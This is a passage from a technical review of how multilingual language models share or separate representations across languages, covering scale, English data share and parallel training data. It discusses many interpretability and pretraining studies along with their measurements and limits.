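The amount of training data is another complication. Google trained the three Gemma 2 models on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, so the largest one was also trained on the most text, and presumably the most text in languages other than English. Zhong and colleagues found a shift towards the native language when they compared Llama 2 with models of the same size trained on more Japanese.

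The prompt may also raise the log ratio, because it lists the options in the language of the question and never in English. A model that is better at attending to its prompt could therefore give the native wording more probability without doing more of its computation in that language. Llama 2 showed a similar effect when it only had to copy a Chinese word, with Chinese rising alongside English in the middle layers. However, the logit lens is biased towards English, which makes the native-language readings in the larger models harder to dismiss.

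A second piece of evidence avoids both problems because it doesn't involve words. Lim and colleagues took the vectors for 50 Belebele questions in many languages and plotted them along the directions in which they vary most. In Gemma 9B, the languages were mostly mixed between layers 18 and 38. In Gemma 27B, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into tight clusters. The languages were also less mixed in Qwen 32B than in Qwen 3B.

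Such plots discard most of each vector, and Holmström and colleagues showed that the discarded part can identify the language almost perfectly. Gemma 9B's vectors may therefore still encode the language, even though the languages mix in the plot. The clusters in Gemma 27B show that language had become one of the main ways in which its vectors differed.

### More accurate, but hardly more consistent

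Accuracy rose with size in both families, but consistency and transfer improved little by comparison. Transfer was strongest between related languages, such as Hindi and Bengali or Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, showed more transfer with European languages than with Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Swahili and Yoruba benefited least from transfer from other languages. Extra parameters barely helped with Yoruba. Even as the models improved overall, they still could not answer in Yoruba what they could answer in other languages. In Gemma 9B, Yoruba's vectors were also the last to move close to those of other languages, and they never fully merged with them.

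The lack of progress on consistency is surprising because higher accuracy should raise agreement by itself. If a model shared nothing between two languages and its wrong answers were spread evenly, its answers to four-option questions would agree 33% of the time at 50% accuracy in each language (25% both right, 8% the same wrong option). At 90% accuracy, they would agree 81% of the time. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) accounts for this by comparing consistency separately for questions that a model gets right in both languages, in one or in neither. The test was designed to compare prompting or training methods, but it would work equally well for comparing model sizes.

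Other work on factual questions found more benefit from scale. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that consistency rose from 0.35 in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to 0.64 in one with 12 billion. In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), larger models in every family transferred more knowledge between languages, though the gains were smaller at the top of the range. Scale clearly helped on questions about films and sport, but not on music, where transfer was already high. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ECLeKTic, on which transfer in Qwen 2.5 improved only up to 14 billion parameters. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which tested 30 models in six languages, found that several models above 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

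Different ranges of model size probably explain part of this disagreement. Going from 1 to 12 billion parameters takes a model from getting few facts right to getting many right, and agreement across languages rises with accuracy. Going from 9 to 27 billion changes less.

The definition of consistency also matters. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only "Paris" with its name in one of 52 other languages. They compared the model's top five predictions with those for the all-English sentence. Larger models gave limited gains in consistency across several families, including Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters. In the larger Llama, the two sentences' representations grew steadily more similar, as measured by CKA, until the middle layer.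 Consistency recovered from the middle layer onwards but hit a bottleneck at the last layer. Ai and colleagues suggest that similar representations may be necessary for consistent answers but not sufficient.

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* supports the first half of that claim. For over 99% of the facts that Gemma and Qwen models recalled consistently, the model could also match the subject or the answer across languages. When a model could match neither, it recalled fewer than 10% of the facts consistently, whatever its size.

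### Does leaving the shared space cause the inconsistency?

Lim and colleagues first checked whether languages with a higher log ratio did worse. The table shows the correlation across languages between the log ratio and the positive transfer each language received from the others.

| Test | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| mMMLU | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
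| mHellaSwag | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Languages that stayed closer to English generally received more transfer, but on Belebele, the test with by far the most languages, the relationship disappeared in the largest model. The Gemma results are erratic. On mHellaSwag the correlation went from −1.0 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.1 in the next and back to −0.9 in the largest, but ten data points can easily produce such jumps. The amount of training text could also explain the correlations, since a model may both fail to bring a language with little text into the English-like region and answer poorly in that language.

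Steering the model is a better test. For each language, Lim and colleagues averaged the difference between the English and native-language vectors at the last token of the prompt over 50 parallel questions. They multiplied this average by a strength γ and added the result to the vectors for new questions. A positive γ pushes the computation towards English and a negative one pushes it away, which they expected to make answers diverge. In Gemma 2B, pushing towards English raised accuracy, most with γ between 2 and 3. Answers became more consistent with the English ones, and the model also got more of the questions it answered correctly in English right in the other languages. Steering worked best in the middle layers. On Belebele it helped most for low-resource languages written in the Latin alphabet, while the gains on mMMLU were smaller.

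The effect was smaller in larger models. In Qwen 32B, steering towards English on mMMLU and mHellaSwag sometimes increased consistency but reduced accuracy.

This fits poorly with the claim that separate processing holds large models back. If it did, the models that had moved furthest from English should gain the most from being steered back towards it. Lim and colleagues offer two explanations, that large models have little room left to improve, or that their representations have become too nonlinear for adding a fixed vector to work. A simpler possibility is that leaving the shared space does little harm to a large model's performance because it has enough knowledge in each language. Lim and colleagues lean towards this view when they suggest that larger models can store and retrieve knowledge in different languages independently.

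Results from other interventions are mixed. Ai and colleagues copied the activity of selected neurons from the all-English sentence into the mixed one. This raised consistency in the smaller Llama but not in the larger, as with steering. In XLM-R, an encoder model, it helped only the larger version. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, in *Can you map it to English?*, studied individual questions instead of whole languages and found that alignment with English affects whether a model answers correctly. That fits the gains in Gemma 2B, but it doesn't establish whether the effect shrinks with scale.

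### Separate spaces in models of one to two billion parameters

The idea that extra capacity lets a model represent languages in separate spaces goes back to Dufter and Schütze's experiments with a tiny BERT. Gemma 27B was trained on roughly 480 tokens per parameter, so it is unlikely to have had spare capacity in the sense that their enlarged model did. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible: a larger model still shares whatever is worth sharing, but also has room to learn details of each language that a small one has to leave out.

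Smaller models can also have distinct spaces for different languages. Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined two decoder models (models that predict the next token), BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters and mGPT with 1.3 billion, along with the encoders multilingual BERT and XLM-R. He borrowed three terms from research on bilingual people. Coordinate learners keep a separate system for each language, sub-coordinate learners go through a dominant language, and compound learners use one common system.

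Basirat gave the models 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 21 languages and measured how much a token's vector reveals about its language:

usable information = 1 − H(language | vector) / H(language)

H is entropy, or uncertainty. The result is 0 if the vector doesn't help identify the language and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. In both decoders, usable information rose through the layers, but it was substantially lower for languages missing from a model's training data, which in BLOOM's case were 13 of the 21. In the encoders, usable information fell after the second layer and recovered only near the top. Basirat concludes that decoders mainly build a distinct space for each language, and that encoders combine this with a common space in their middle layers. He found little sign that any model works through a dominant language.

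Basirat then asked which entries of a vector contribute differently to predicting the next token in different languages. In BLOOM, about 40–50% of entries did so for languages it had not been trained on, and a larger share did for languages it had been trained on. For the trained languages, the proportion fell gradually towards the top layers, which he interprets as some sharing between languages there. In mGPT, the proportion rose through all the layers.

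These results show that including a language in the training data makes it more distinct, but they are weaker evidence against sharing. A vector's language can be identifiable even when meanings are arranged the same way as in other languages, and with around 20,000 tokens per language, a statistical test will detect even tiny differences. Basirat's interpretation gets some support from BLOOM's upper layers, where parts of speech such as nouns and verbs clustered within each language's region instead of across languages. But both decoders are smaller than any of the models Lim and colleagues tested, and Lim and colleagues found that their small models were confined to a mostly shared space, so the two methods must be measuring different things.

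### How both results on scale could be true

The conflict with Anthropic's result may have the same cause. Feature overlap and the log ratio measure different things, so both can rise at once. For example, a small model might activate 100 features for a Hindi text and 100 for its English translation, with 40 in common, which gives an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. A larger model might activate 200 for each text, with 120 in common, which gives an overlap of 120/280, or 0.43. The larger model shares a greater proportion of its features, but it also activates 80 features only for the Hindi text, compared with 60 in the small model. If those 80 features strongly raise the logits of Hindi words, the logit lens will show Hindi.

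The clusters in Gemma 27B are also compatible with this, since languages can occupy separate regions that have a similar internal structure, as Pires and colleagues found in multilingual BERT.

Some evidence suggests that larger or better models separate languages more clearly while also sharing more across them. In *Decomposing Multilingual Representations*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how E5 and Qwen models separate linguistic form from meaning. Larger models separated the two robustly with fewer circuits, which would leave more of the network for content that all languages can use. Encoders spread this separation over many features, while decoders relied on a few highly specific ones. Training on what the researchers call high-clarity data produced sophisticated separation even in small models. Chen and colleagues found that later generations of a model series use a larger proportion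 of shared neurons across six languages, and that this proportion generally rises with multilingual ability across families. But because they compared generations, better training data could explain the trend as easily as scale.

The studies also used different tasks. Anthropic collected features from whole paragraphs that the model was only reading, while Lim and colleagues looked at the last token before an answer, where a model has begun to prepare its output. But a large model can still share features across languages when it answers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it used the same features for opposites and for size to complete a prompt in English, French or Chinese. The need to write in the native language can't explain the shift in the larger Gemma and Qwen models either, since they answered with a letter.

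Differences between model families could contribute to the conflict, since the families differed widely in Bogdanov and Huang's comparison. However, Karne studied three sizes of Gemma 3, close to those of Gemma 2, and reported no collapse of feature overlap in the largest. Gemma 3 is a newer generation with different training data, so the match is imperfect, but Karne's result makes the choice of measure a more likely reason for the conflict than the choice of family.

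Karne's results also suggest that depth matters. In the 27-billion-parameter model, content features shared by English and Russian were inactive more often on the Serbian version of a sentence than on an English paraphrase. The gap was 6 points at layer 16 and 23 points at layer 53. Later layers thus favour the languages with the most training text, so a study of mainly later layers will find less sharing than a study of middle layers. However, the two smaller models showed a similar pattern, so depth alone can't explain a difference between sizes.

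The evidence doesn't yet show whether the language-specific part of a large model holds mostly form, such as Hindi words and grammar, or separate copies of knowledge. If it holds mostly form, the results of Anthropic and of Lim and colleagues are easy to reconcile. If knowledge is stored separately, a correction or a new fact learned in one language might not reach the others. Qwen 32B lost accuracy when Lim and colleagues steered it towards English, which hints at some separate knowledge, since the steering may have overridden correct answers that the model could reach only in the native language. The loss could also be ordinary damage from adding a large vector to a model that was working well without it.

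## Training models with different shares of English, 2025–2026

Released models differ in many ways besides their data mix, so researchers in 2025 and 2026 trained series of small models that differed mainly in their proportion of English. In one series of 12-layer models, a representation space shared across languages formed in the middle layers at every proportion of English from 90% down to zero. It is less certain how much the proportion of English determines which language that space favours, because most of the evidence on this comes from released models.

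### Estimating the mix of released models

Developers rarely publish the proportion of each language in their training data, so in May 2026 Takase and Honda estimated these proportions from 100,000 texts that each model generated without a prompt. They also counted the languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for language models.

| Text or model | English | Chinese | Japanese | French |
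|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7% | 16.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4% | 0.1% | 36.4% | 0.0% |

By these estimates, all of the models lean towards English much more than the web does. The gap between Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 in Chinese is large enough to believe, but smaller differences are not, because of how Takase and Honda checked the method. They used Kendall's rank correlation:

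τ = (pairs of languages in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The best coefficient for Llama 2 was 0.80, which means that about 90% of the pairs were in the right order. For LLM-jp-3 and OLMo, whose training text is public, the coefficient was between 0.61 and 0.71, which means that roughly 80–86% of pairs were in the right order. Comparing ranks doesn't reveal errors in the proportions themselves. For example, if a model wrote French half as often as its training text would suggest, French might keep its rank even though its estimated share was wrong by a factor of two.

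Even exact proportions wouldn't be enough, because Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 also differ in vocabulary, architecture, and the amount and quality of their training text.

### Five languages in four proportions

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, which Harrasse, Draye and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in February 2026, avoids most of these complications. They trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English at 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text and the other four languages sharing the rest equally. They did this at two sizes:

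- Models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, trained on web text.
- Models with 4 layers and about 69 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, in translation for the other four languages.

They also trained a 12-layer model with no English at all and 25% of each of the other languages.

The 12-layer models were each trained on 3.55 billion tokens, so the amount of German fell from about 710 million tokens in the most balanced mix to 89 million in the mix with the most English. Because each language's share and amount changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

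All of the models used the same vocabulary of 119,547 tokens, which Harrasse and colleagues built from equal amounts of text in each language. Ordinarily, a mostly English training mix tends to come with a mostly English vocabulary, which cuts Arabic words into smaller pieces. Using the same vocabulary for every model removes that link, but Arabic words still took 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English words.

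To find features, they trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. Lindsey and colleagues had used the same type of dictionary on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew the training activations equally from all five languages, which avoids the bias towards English in the dictionaries that Brinkmann and colleagues used.

### An entropy score for features

The main measurement asks how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the five languages. Harrasse and colleagues took sequences of 16 tokens and counted, for each language, the sequences in which the feature was active at least once. Dividing each count by the total gives five shares, p₁ to p₅, and the score is their normalised entropy:

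H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one active equally often in all five scores 1. A feature with 60% of its activity in English and 10% in each of the other four languages scores 0.76. With natural logarithms, English contributes 0.31 to the sum and each other language contributes 0.23, for a total of 1.23. Dividing that total by log 5, which is 1.61, gives the score.

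So a feature can strongly prefer one language and still get a high score. Under another definition in the same paper, a feature is specific to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature that meets the 3% threshold and has the 60/10/10/10/10 split would count as specific to English and also have a multilingual score of 0.76.

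Harrasse and colleagues calculated the score in two ways, once from a large general sample and once from only the 100 sequences that activated each feature most strongly. They mainly report the second. Many features in the lowest layers respond to a single token, such as one German word, but also weakly to unrelated tokens in other languages. The general sample includes these weak responses, which make such features look more multilingual than they are. The researchers then averaged the scores within each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

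The score does not use translations. A feature that responds to commas could score close to 1, so a high average shows that a model uses the same features across languages, but not that it uses them for the same meanings. Feature overlap between translations is better evidence of shared meaning.

### The middle-layer rise in every 12-layer mix

In the 12-layer models trained on all four mixes with English, the average score was fairly low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the output. The model trained without English followed the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar rise, but its dictionary was coarser. Its score also jumped again in the last layer, possibly because of how the dictionary was trained.

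The 4-layer models had no such rise, and their scores were similar in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a certain model size. That may be right, since four layers leave little room for separate stages of reading words, combining meanings and choosing output. But these models also trained on much simpler text, which could explain the difference instead, and the researchers did not train a 4-layer model on web text to check.

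They also traced how individual predictions arose, which gives some evidence about meaning. For prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday" and a list of seasons, they graphed the influential features and grouped those with similar functions by hand. When the next word was a content word, the middle-layer groups were active in several languages under every mix. When it was a preposition, the groups were mostly specific to one language, much as Schut and colleagues had found that function words rarely passed through English. Some graphs from the model trained on 90% English had no group of English features in the late layers, so even that model did not always rely on English.

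These graphs are selected examples, and some differed between mixes. When the training data was 90% English, the graph for an Arabic prompt asking for the opposite of "men" lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most other languages. The group did appear in the Arabic graph with 50% English. The mix can therefore affect whether a model uses a shared feature for a particular language, even if the average curve barely changes.

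Harrasse and colleagues report that the overlap between features specific to English and features specific to another language rose from 77% to 84% as the English share of the training data grew from 20% to 90%. They define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of its activity is in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if its activity were split exactly in half between them, so the overlap should be close to zero. Until it is clear what the percentages measure, they can't be used as evidence that a larger share of English brings other languages' representations closer to those of English.

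### Is the shared space an "architectural property"?

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is "an architectural property rather than a consequence of language dominance". The second half of this claim has good support. If a model with no English and no dominant language develops the same curve, neither English nor a dominant language is necessary for it.

The experiment does not establish the first half of this claim, that architecture causes sharing. Showing that would require varying the architecture while holding the data constant, and the researchers did roughly the reverse. When they did use a shallower model, the middle-layer rise disappeared. Sharing could just as well come from the languages themselves, which describe the same world and have similar statistical structure. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found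 that even separate models, each trained on a single language, develop representations that a rotation can align.

The models' small size also makes this a lenient test. According to the capacity argument, small models are under the most pressure to share representations, so a shared space would be expected at 178 million parameters under any mix. More than half of those parameters (119,547 × 768, or 92 million) are in the table of token vectors, leaving only about 86 million for the layers. Leino and Tiedemann found a partly shared space in models with 1.4 billion parameters, even without added parallel data, so the result probably holds at that size too. However, the shift towards the language of the prompt that Lim and colleagues reported appeared only in models with 7 billion parameters or more.

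The evidence also covers only five languages, all of which have large amounts of text on the web. No language included in a mix made up less than 2.5% of it. German made up only 0.17% of Llama 2's training data, but that was still nearly four times as many German tokens as any of these models had. These models therefore can't show what happens to a language that has both a tiny share and little text.

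The amount of sharing may also vary even when the curve is stable. In the experiments with cloned English in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, the representations of the two copies became more similar when one copy was rarer, possibly because each training update for one copy then helped the other more.

A dominant language might therefore strengthen sharing, provided the model can reuse what it learns from that language when processing the other. That reuse is unusually easy when both languages are copies of English, but Arabic and English have much less in common. The layer average may also be too coarse to detect a modest effect, since it gives 0.76 to a mostly English feature.

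### English from 0% to 100% in larger models

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues trained larger models on more languages in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (October 2025). Their models had 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 languages, from Spanish and Russian to Swahili and Burmese. They balanced the non-English languages with the same kind of formula as XLM-R and almost the same exponent, about 0.3.

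The researchers varied the share of English in two ways. The first design kept the total at 100 billion tokens and raised English from 0% to 100%, so each added English token replaced one in another language. The second kept the non-English text at about 90 billion tokens and added English on top, up to 60% of the mix. At 60% English, the other 29 languages had about 38 billion tokens in the first design, less than half of what they had in the second.

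When the total amount of training text was fixed, the loss on other languages (the error in predicting the next token) was stable until English reached about 40% of the mix, and it rose from 50%. When the amount of non-English text was fixed instead, the loss hardly changed even at 60% English. The results were similar at both model sizes. The higher loss in the first design therefore came mainly from the reduction in non-English text rather than from the presence of English.

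In the second design, adding English doubled the total training text from 112 to 224 billion tokens, so the models with the highest English share also trained for longer. The longer training may have made up for some interference from English.

Scores on multilingual tests didn't fall in either design, even where the loss got worse. The tests may have been too hard to show the damage. In a related experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens of English scored only about 38% on the English version of Belebele, where guessing gives 25%.

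Foroutan and colleagues revisited the curse of multilinguality by holding English at 40% of the mix and increasing the number of languages from 25 to 400. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to their available text, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave rarer languages a larger share, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute the curse to the finite capacity of models and the poor quality of much text in rare languages, not to the number of languages.

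They also tested whether a related language works better than English as the main language in the mix. For a group of mainly Slavic languages, English and Russian worked about equally well up to 50% of the mix. Beyond that, when the smaller languages had little text, Russian was slightly better. A combination of the two gave the lowest loss. The order in which languages entered training made no difference to the final loss on the non-English languages.

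None of these experiments measured representations. At 40% English in the fixed-total design, the 1.1-billion-parameter model still trained on 3.8 billion tokens of French. It could have reached a good loss on French by sharing features with English or by learning French largely separately from English, and the loss would not show which.

### Better alignment without lower loss

*Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, November 2026) shows that alignment can change a great deal while loss stays almost the same. Von Rad and colleagues trained 39 models with about 1 billion parameters, each on one or two of the five languages that Harrasse and colleagues used. Every bilingual model used equal shares of English and one other language. The researchers varied the vocabulary, which always had 64,000 tokens but was built from 419, 20, five or two languages. A vocabulary built from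 419 languages has few tokens for German.

They measured alignment as the share of sentences that were closer to their own translation than to any other candidate, in both directions. Vocabularies built for fewer languages generally raised this share, mainly in layers 0 to 8 of 16. The English–German model first reached 90% at layer 13 with the 419-language vocabulary and at layer 10 with the two-language one. The later layers were already well aligned with every vocabulary.

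To measure transfer, they compared each bilingual model with a model trained on one language alone, after both had read the same amount of that language:

transfer = (loss of one-language model − loss of bilingual model) / loss of one-language model

A positive transfer value means the second language helped. Averaged over the four languages paired with English, transfer from English was between −0.2% and −0.7% under all four vocabularies, with no significant difference between the vocabularies. French gained from English, German was little affected, and Arabic and Chinese lost slightly. This order was the same under every vocabulary, regardless of how well aligned the languages were.

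A flat loss curve, like those Foroutan and colleagues found, is therefore poor evidence that sharing is constant. Similar losses do not even guarantee similar task scores. In their experiment with 25 languages, the two sampling methods gave almost identical English losses but English test scores of 50% and 43%. The effect of the vocabulary also supports the decision by Harrasse and colleagues to use the same one for every mix. With a different vocabulary for each mix, they could have mistaken a difference in word fragments for an effect of the data.

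### Forming a shared space and favouring a language

A model can have a shared space at any data mix, but the mix determines which language that space is closest to. The entropy score measures only whether a shared space forms. A feature that is active equally often in five languages scores 1 even if it promotes English words most strongly, as many shared features do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Identifying the favoured language requires other measurements, such as the logit lens. That method showed less English in Swallow and Apertus than in Llama 2.

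Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, looked for traces of the training mix in six released models. At each layer, they trained a classifier to identify the language of a sentence and obtained from it one direction for each of five languages. They then assigned every token in the model's vocabulary to the direction it aligned with most closely. For each language, they found the layer where the most tokens were assigned to its direction and counted how many of those tokens were written in that language.

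Chinese tokens made up 16.4% of the tokens assigned to the Chinese direction in three models trained on substantial amounts of Chinese, and 3.9% in two models trained mostly on English. Kim and Lee conclude that a language with enough training text forms a clearer direction. They estimate that Chinese made up about 20% of the training text in the first group and below 5% in the second. These estimates roughly agree with Takase and Honda's for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

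The vocabularies alone could explain this difference. If tokens fell along the five directions at random, the match for Chinese would equal the percentage of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary, and Kim and Lee do not subtract this baseline. The three models with more Chinese are all versions of Qwen 2.5, while the other two are versions of Llama 3.1, so this is in effect a comparison of two vocabularies. Spanish, French and German scored 2% or less in all six models, probably because the test recognised their tokens mainly by accented letters. The result is weak evidence that training coverage has an effect.

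The models of Harrasse and colleagues offer a cleaner test, because they share a vocabulary and are public. One existing result suggests that the mix affects the default output language. In the late layers, a few features are active on more than half of all tokens in their language, and replacing one language's features with another's pushes the output towards the new language. Dominant languages had fewer of these features, perhaps because a weaker signal is enough to produce the default language. Running the logit lens on all five 12-layer models would test directly whether the mix sets the latent language. If it does, English should fade from the middle layers as its share falls from 90% to 20%, and the model without English should favour another language or none, while the rise in shared features stays the same across the models.

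## Adding translated text to the training data, 2026

Many developers add parallel data, or translated text, to the training mix because they believe it teaches a model to represent different languages in the same way. Leino and Tiedemann give Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma 3 and the Finnish–English model Poro 34B as examples. In 2026, three groups tested this belief by training models from scratch with different amounts or arrangements of parallel data. It had a large effect on translation and a much smaller effect on whether the models formed a shared representation space across languages.

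### How a translation could align two languages

Suppose a training text contains "The dog is asleep" followed by "Le chien dort". After "Le", a model that doesn't use the English sentence might give "chien" a probability of 2%, for a loss of 5.6 bits (−log₂ 0.02). If an attention step brings in information from the vector for "dog", the probability could rise to 90% and the loss fall to 0.15 bits. Training would then adjust the layers that build the vector for "dog" so that later layers can get "chien" from it. Giving the two words similar vectors may be the easiest way to do this.

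Attention can link a sentence to its translation only if both are in the same training sequence. Even then, the model could keep the two languages separate instead of developing a shared space, and learn to convert English words into French ones just before the output.

### Bilingual text in ordinary web data

Training data can contain many translations even if developers never deliberately add any. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They split the text into documents or parts of documents and found that 1.4% of these mixed English with at least one of 44 other languages, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. PaLM's training text included over 30 million translated sentence pairs.

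To test the effect of these translation pairs, the researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without them. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing the pairs lowered BLEU from 12.5 to 5.1 in the smaller model but only from 24.0 to 22.2 in the larger. With five example translations in the prompt, the smaller model lost 5.9 points and the larger lost 3.0. The larger model evidently depended less on explicit translations, although both models trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one.

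In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages without adding any parallel data. The training text still contained matching sentences, not necessarily from the same document, at rates from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish. By the end of training, the model translated 32.1% of test words correctly. Körner and colleagues counted how often each word, its translation and the two together (within 150 characters) had appeared in the training text. These counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first translated a word correctly, so such a model probably doesn't learn to match words mainly from text where a word appears near its translation.

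### Removing mixed-language documents

In January 2026, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested what happens when bilingual web pages are missing. They started with 60 billion tokens of web text in each of English, German, Spanish and French. A language detector labelled every sentence, and they calculated how mixed each document was:

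H = −(p log p + q log q)

where p is the share of English in the document and q the share of the other language. They kept documents with H above 0.1 as candidates. With natural logarithms, a document reaches that value when about 2% of it is in the second language. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then confirmed which candidates were really bilingual, about 2% of the corpus, and sorted them into three groups:

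- **Parallel documents (14%)** give the same content in both languages, such as thesis abstracts, dictionary entries and Airbnb listings.
- **Code-switching documents (72%)** use two languages for related content without translating it, such as forum discussions and articles with foreign quotations.
- **Miscellaneous documents (14%)** combine unrelated text, such as an English passage about forest fires and a French notice about Flash Player.

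For each pairing of English with another language, they trained a separate 1.35-billion-parameter model on each of four versions of the corpus, for a total of 12 models. The table shows BLEU averaged over six translation directions and, for German and Spanish only, the percentage of exact answers on two cross-lingual question-answering tests. In XQuAD, the passage was in one language and the question and answer in another. In MLQA, only the question was in a different language.

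| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD | MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web documents | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| Parallel documents put back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| Code-switching documents put back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

Removing the bilingual documents lowered BLEU by a reported 56%, although the scores for the six directions average 10.3, a fall of 54%. Adding back the parallel documents, only about 0.3% of the corpus, recovered most of the loss. Code-switching documents were five times as common but helped much less, adding 3 to 8 points in French and Spanish and almost nothing in German.

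Part of the fall in BLEU came from output in the wrong language. When asked to translate English into German, the model trained without bilingual documents produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Otherwise, it mostly repeated the English. Even when it did produce German, it scored 7.7, compared with the other model's 17.4, and tended to lose detail, for example by translating "kids" as "Familie" (family).

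XQuAD scores fell by just under 10%, and the gap lasted throughout training. MLQA scores rose slightly. Scores on understanding and reasoning tests mostly stayed within a point or two, but these tests are weak evidence about sharing because a model can answer a French question using only what it learned from French text. Some scores were also close to chance, such as 48–54% on a test of whether two French sentences are paraphrases, where guessing gives 50%.

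Shao and colleagues' measurements of the representations are more informative. They checked how often a sentence or word's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation. At layer 12 of 24, this was true of 93.7% of sentences in the model trained on everything and 92.5% in the model trained without bilingual documents. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1% without those documents, and at layer 6 it fell from 40.7% to 19.7%. Removing bilingual documents thus barely affected how well the model aligned sentences, but made it match individual words less precisely. This fits the results of Deshpande and colleagues, whose parallel data mainly improved word alignment.

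The filter checked each document on its own, so it would not remove an English page and its French version if they were stored as separate documents. The experiment therefore shows that a model can align sentences without seeing two languages in one document, but not that it can do so without any translated content. All four languages also use the Latin alphabet.

The weak effect of code-switching seems to contradict *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which describes code-switching as key to multilingual ability. But the improvements reported there came from adding synthetic code-switching. Researchers who insert foreign words into a text can choose translations of the words they replace, which gives the model some of the information it would get from parallel data but usually doesn't get from natural code-switching.

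### English and Finnish with 0 to 5% parallel data

In March 2026, Leino and Tiedemann took the opposite approach and added parallel data in controlled amounts. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, about 80% English and 20% Finnish. Translated sentence pairs from web crawls and film subtitles made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. The pairs totaled about 4.5 billion tokens, so the 5% model was trained on each pair about twice. The researchers presented the pairs in 60 formats, such as an instruction to translate followed by the answer, to stop the models from learning one fixed layout. They kept ordinary English and Finnish documents in separate training sequences so that attention could not link them.

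Collections of translated sentences differ from ordinary web text in subject and style, and this alone could change a model. To control for this, Leino and Tiedemann drew 5% of every model's training text from these collections and varied only how much of that text appeared as translated pairs. The 0% model was therefore probably trained on many of the same sentences in both languages, but never side by side.

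The amount of parallel data made almost no difference to the finished models. When plotted along the two directions of greatest variation, English and Finnish sentence vectors overlapped in the same middle layers of all four models. In all four, PWCCA, the correlation-based score, peaked near 0.7, and the share of language-neutral neurons peaked at close to 60%.

The table gives the neuron counts. Leino and Tiedemann scored each of a model's 132,096 neurons by how well its activity separated sentences in one language from those in the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They classed neurons as language-specific if they scored at least 0.75, and as neutral if they scored at most 0.55 for both languages.

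| | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons specific to Finnish | 4,666 | 4,485 | 4,538 | 4,531 |
| Neurons specific to English | 3,448 | 3,208 | 3,165 | 3,201 |
| Neutral neurons | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Coherence lost when steered into Finnish | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Parallel data reduced the number of Finnish-specific neurons by 3–4% and English-specific ones by 7–8%. The effect was about the same whether parallel data made up 1% or 5% of the mix, which is odd if the translations were responsible. With only one model per mix, the difference could be due to chance. Leino and Tiedemann also question whether these counts measure alignment at all. After an early drop, the number of language-specific neurons grew in every model until the end of training, while PWCCA showed strong sharing.

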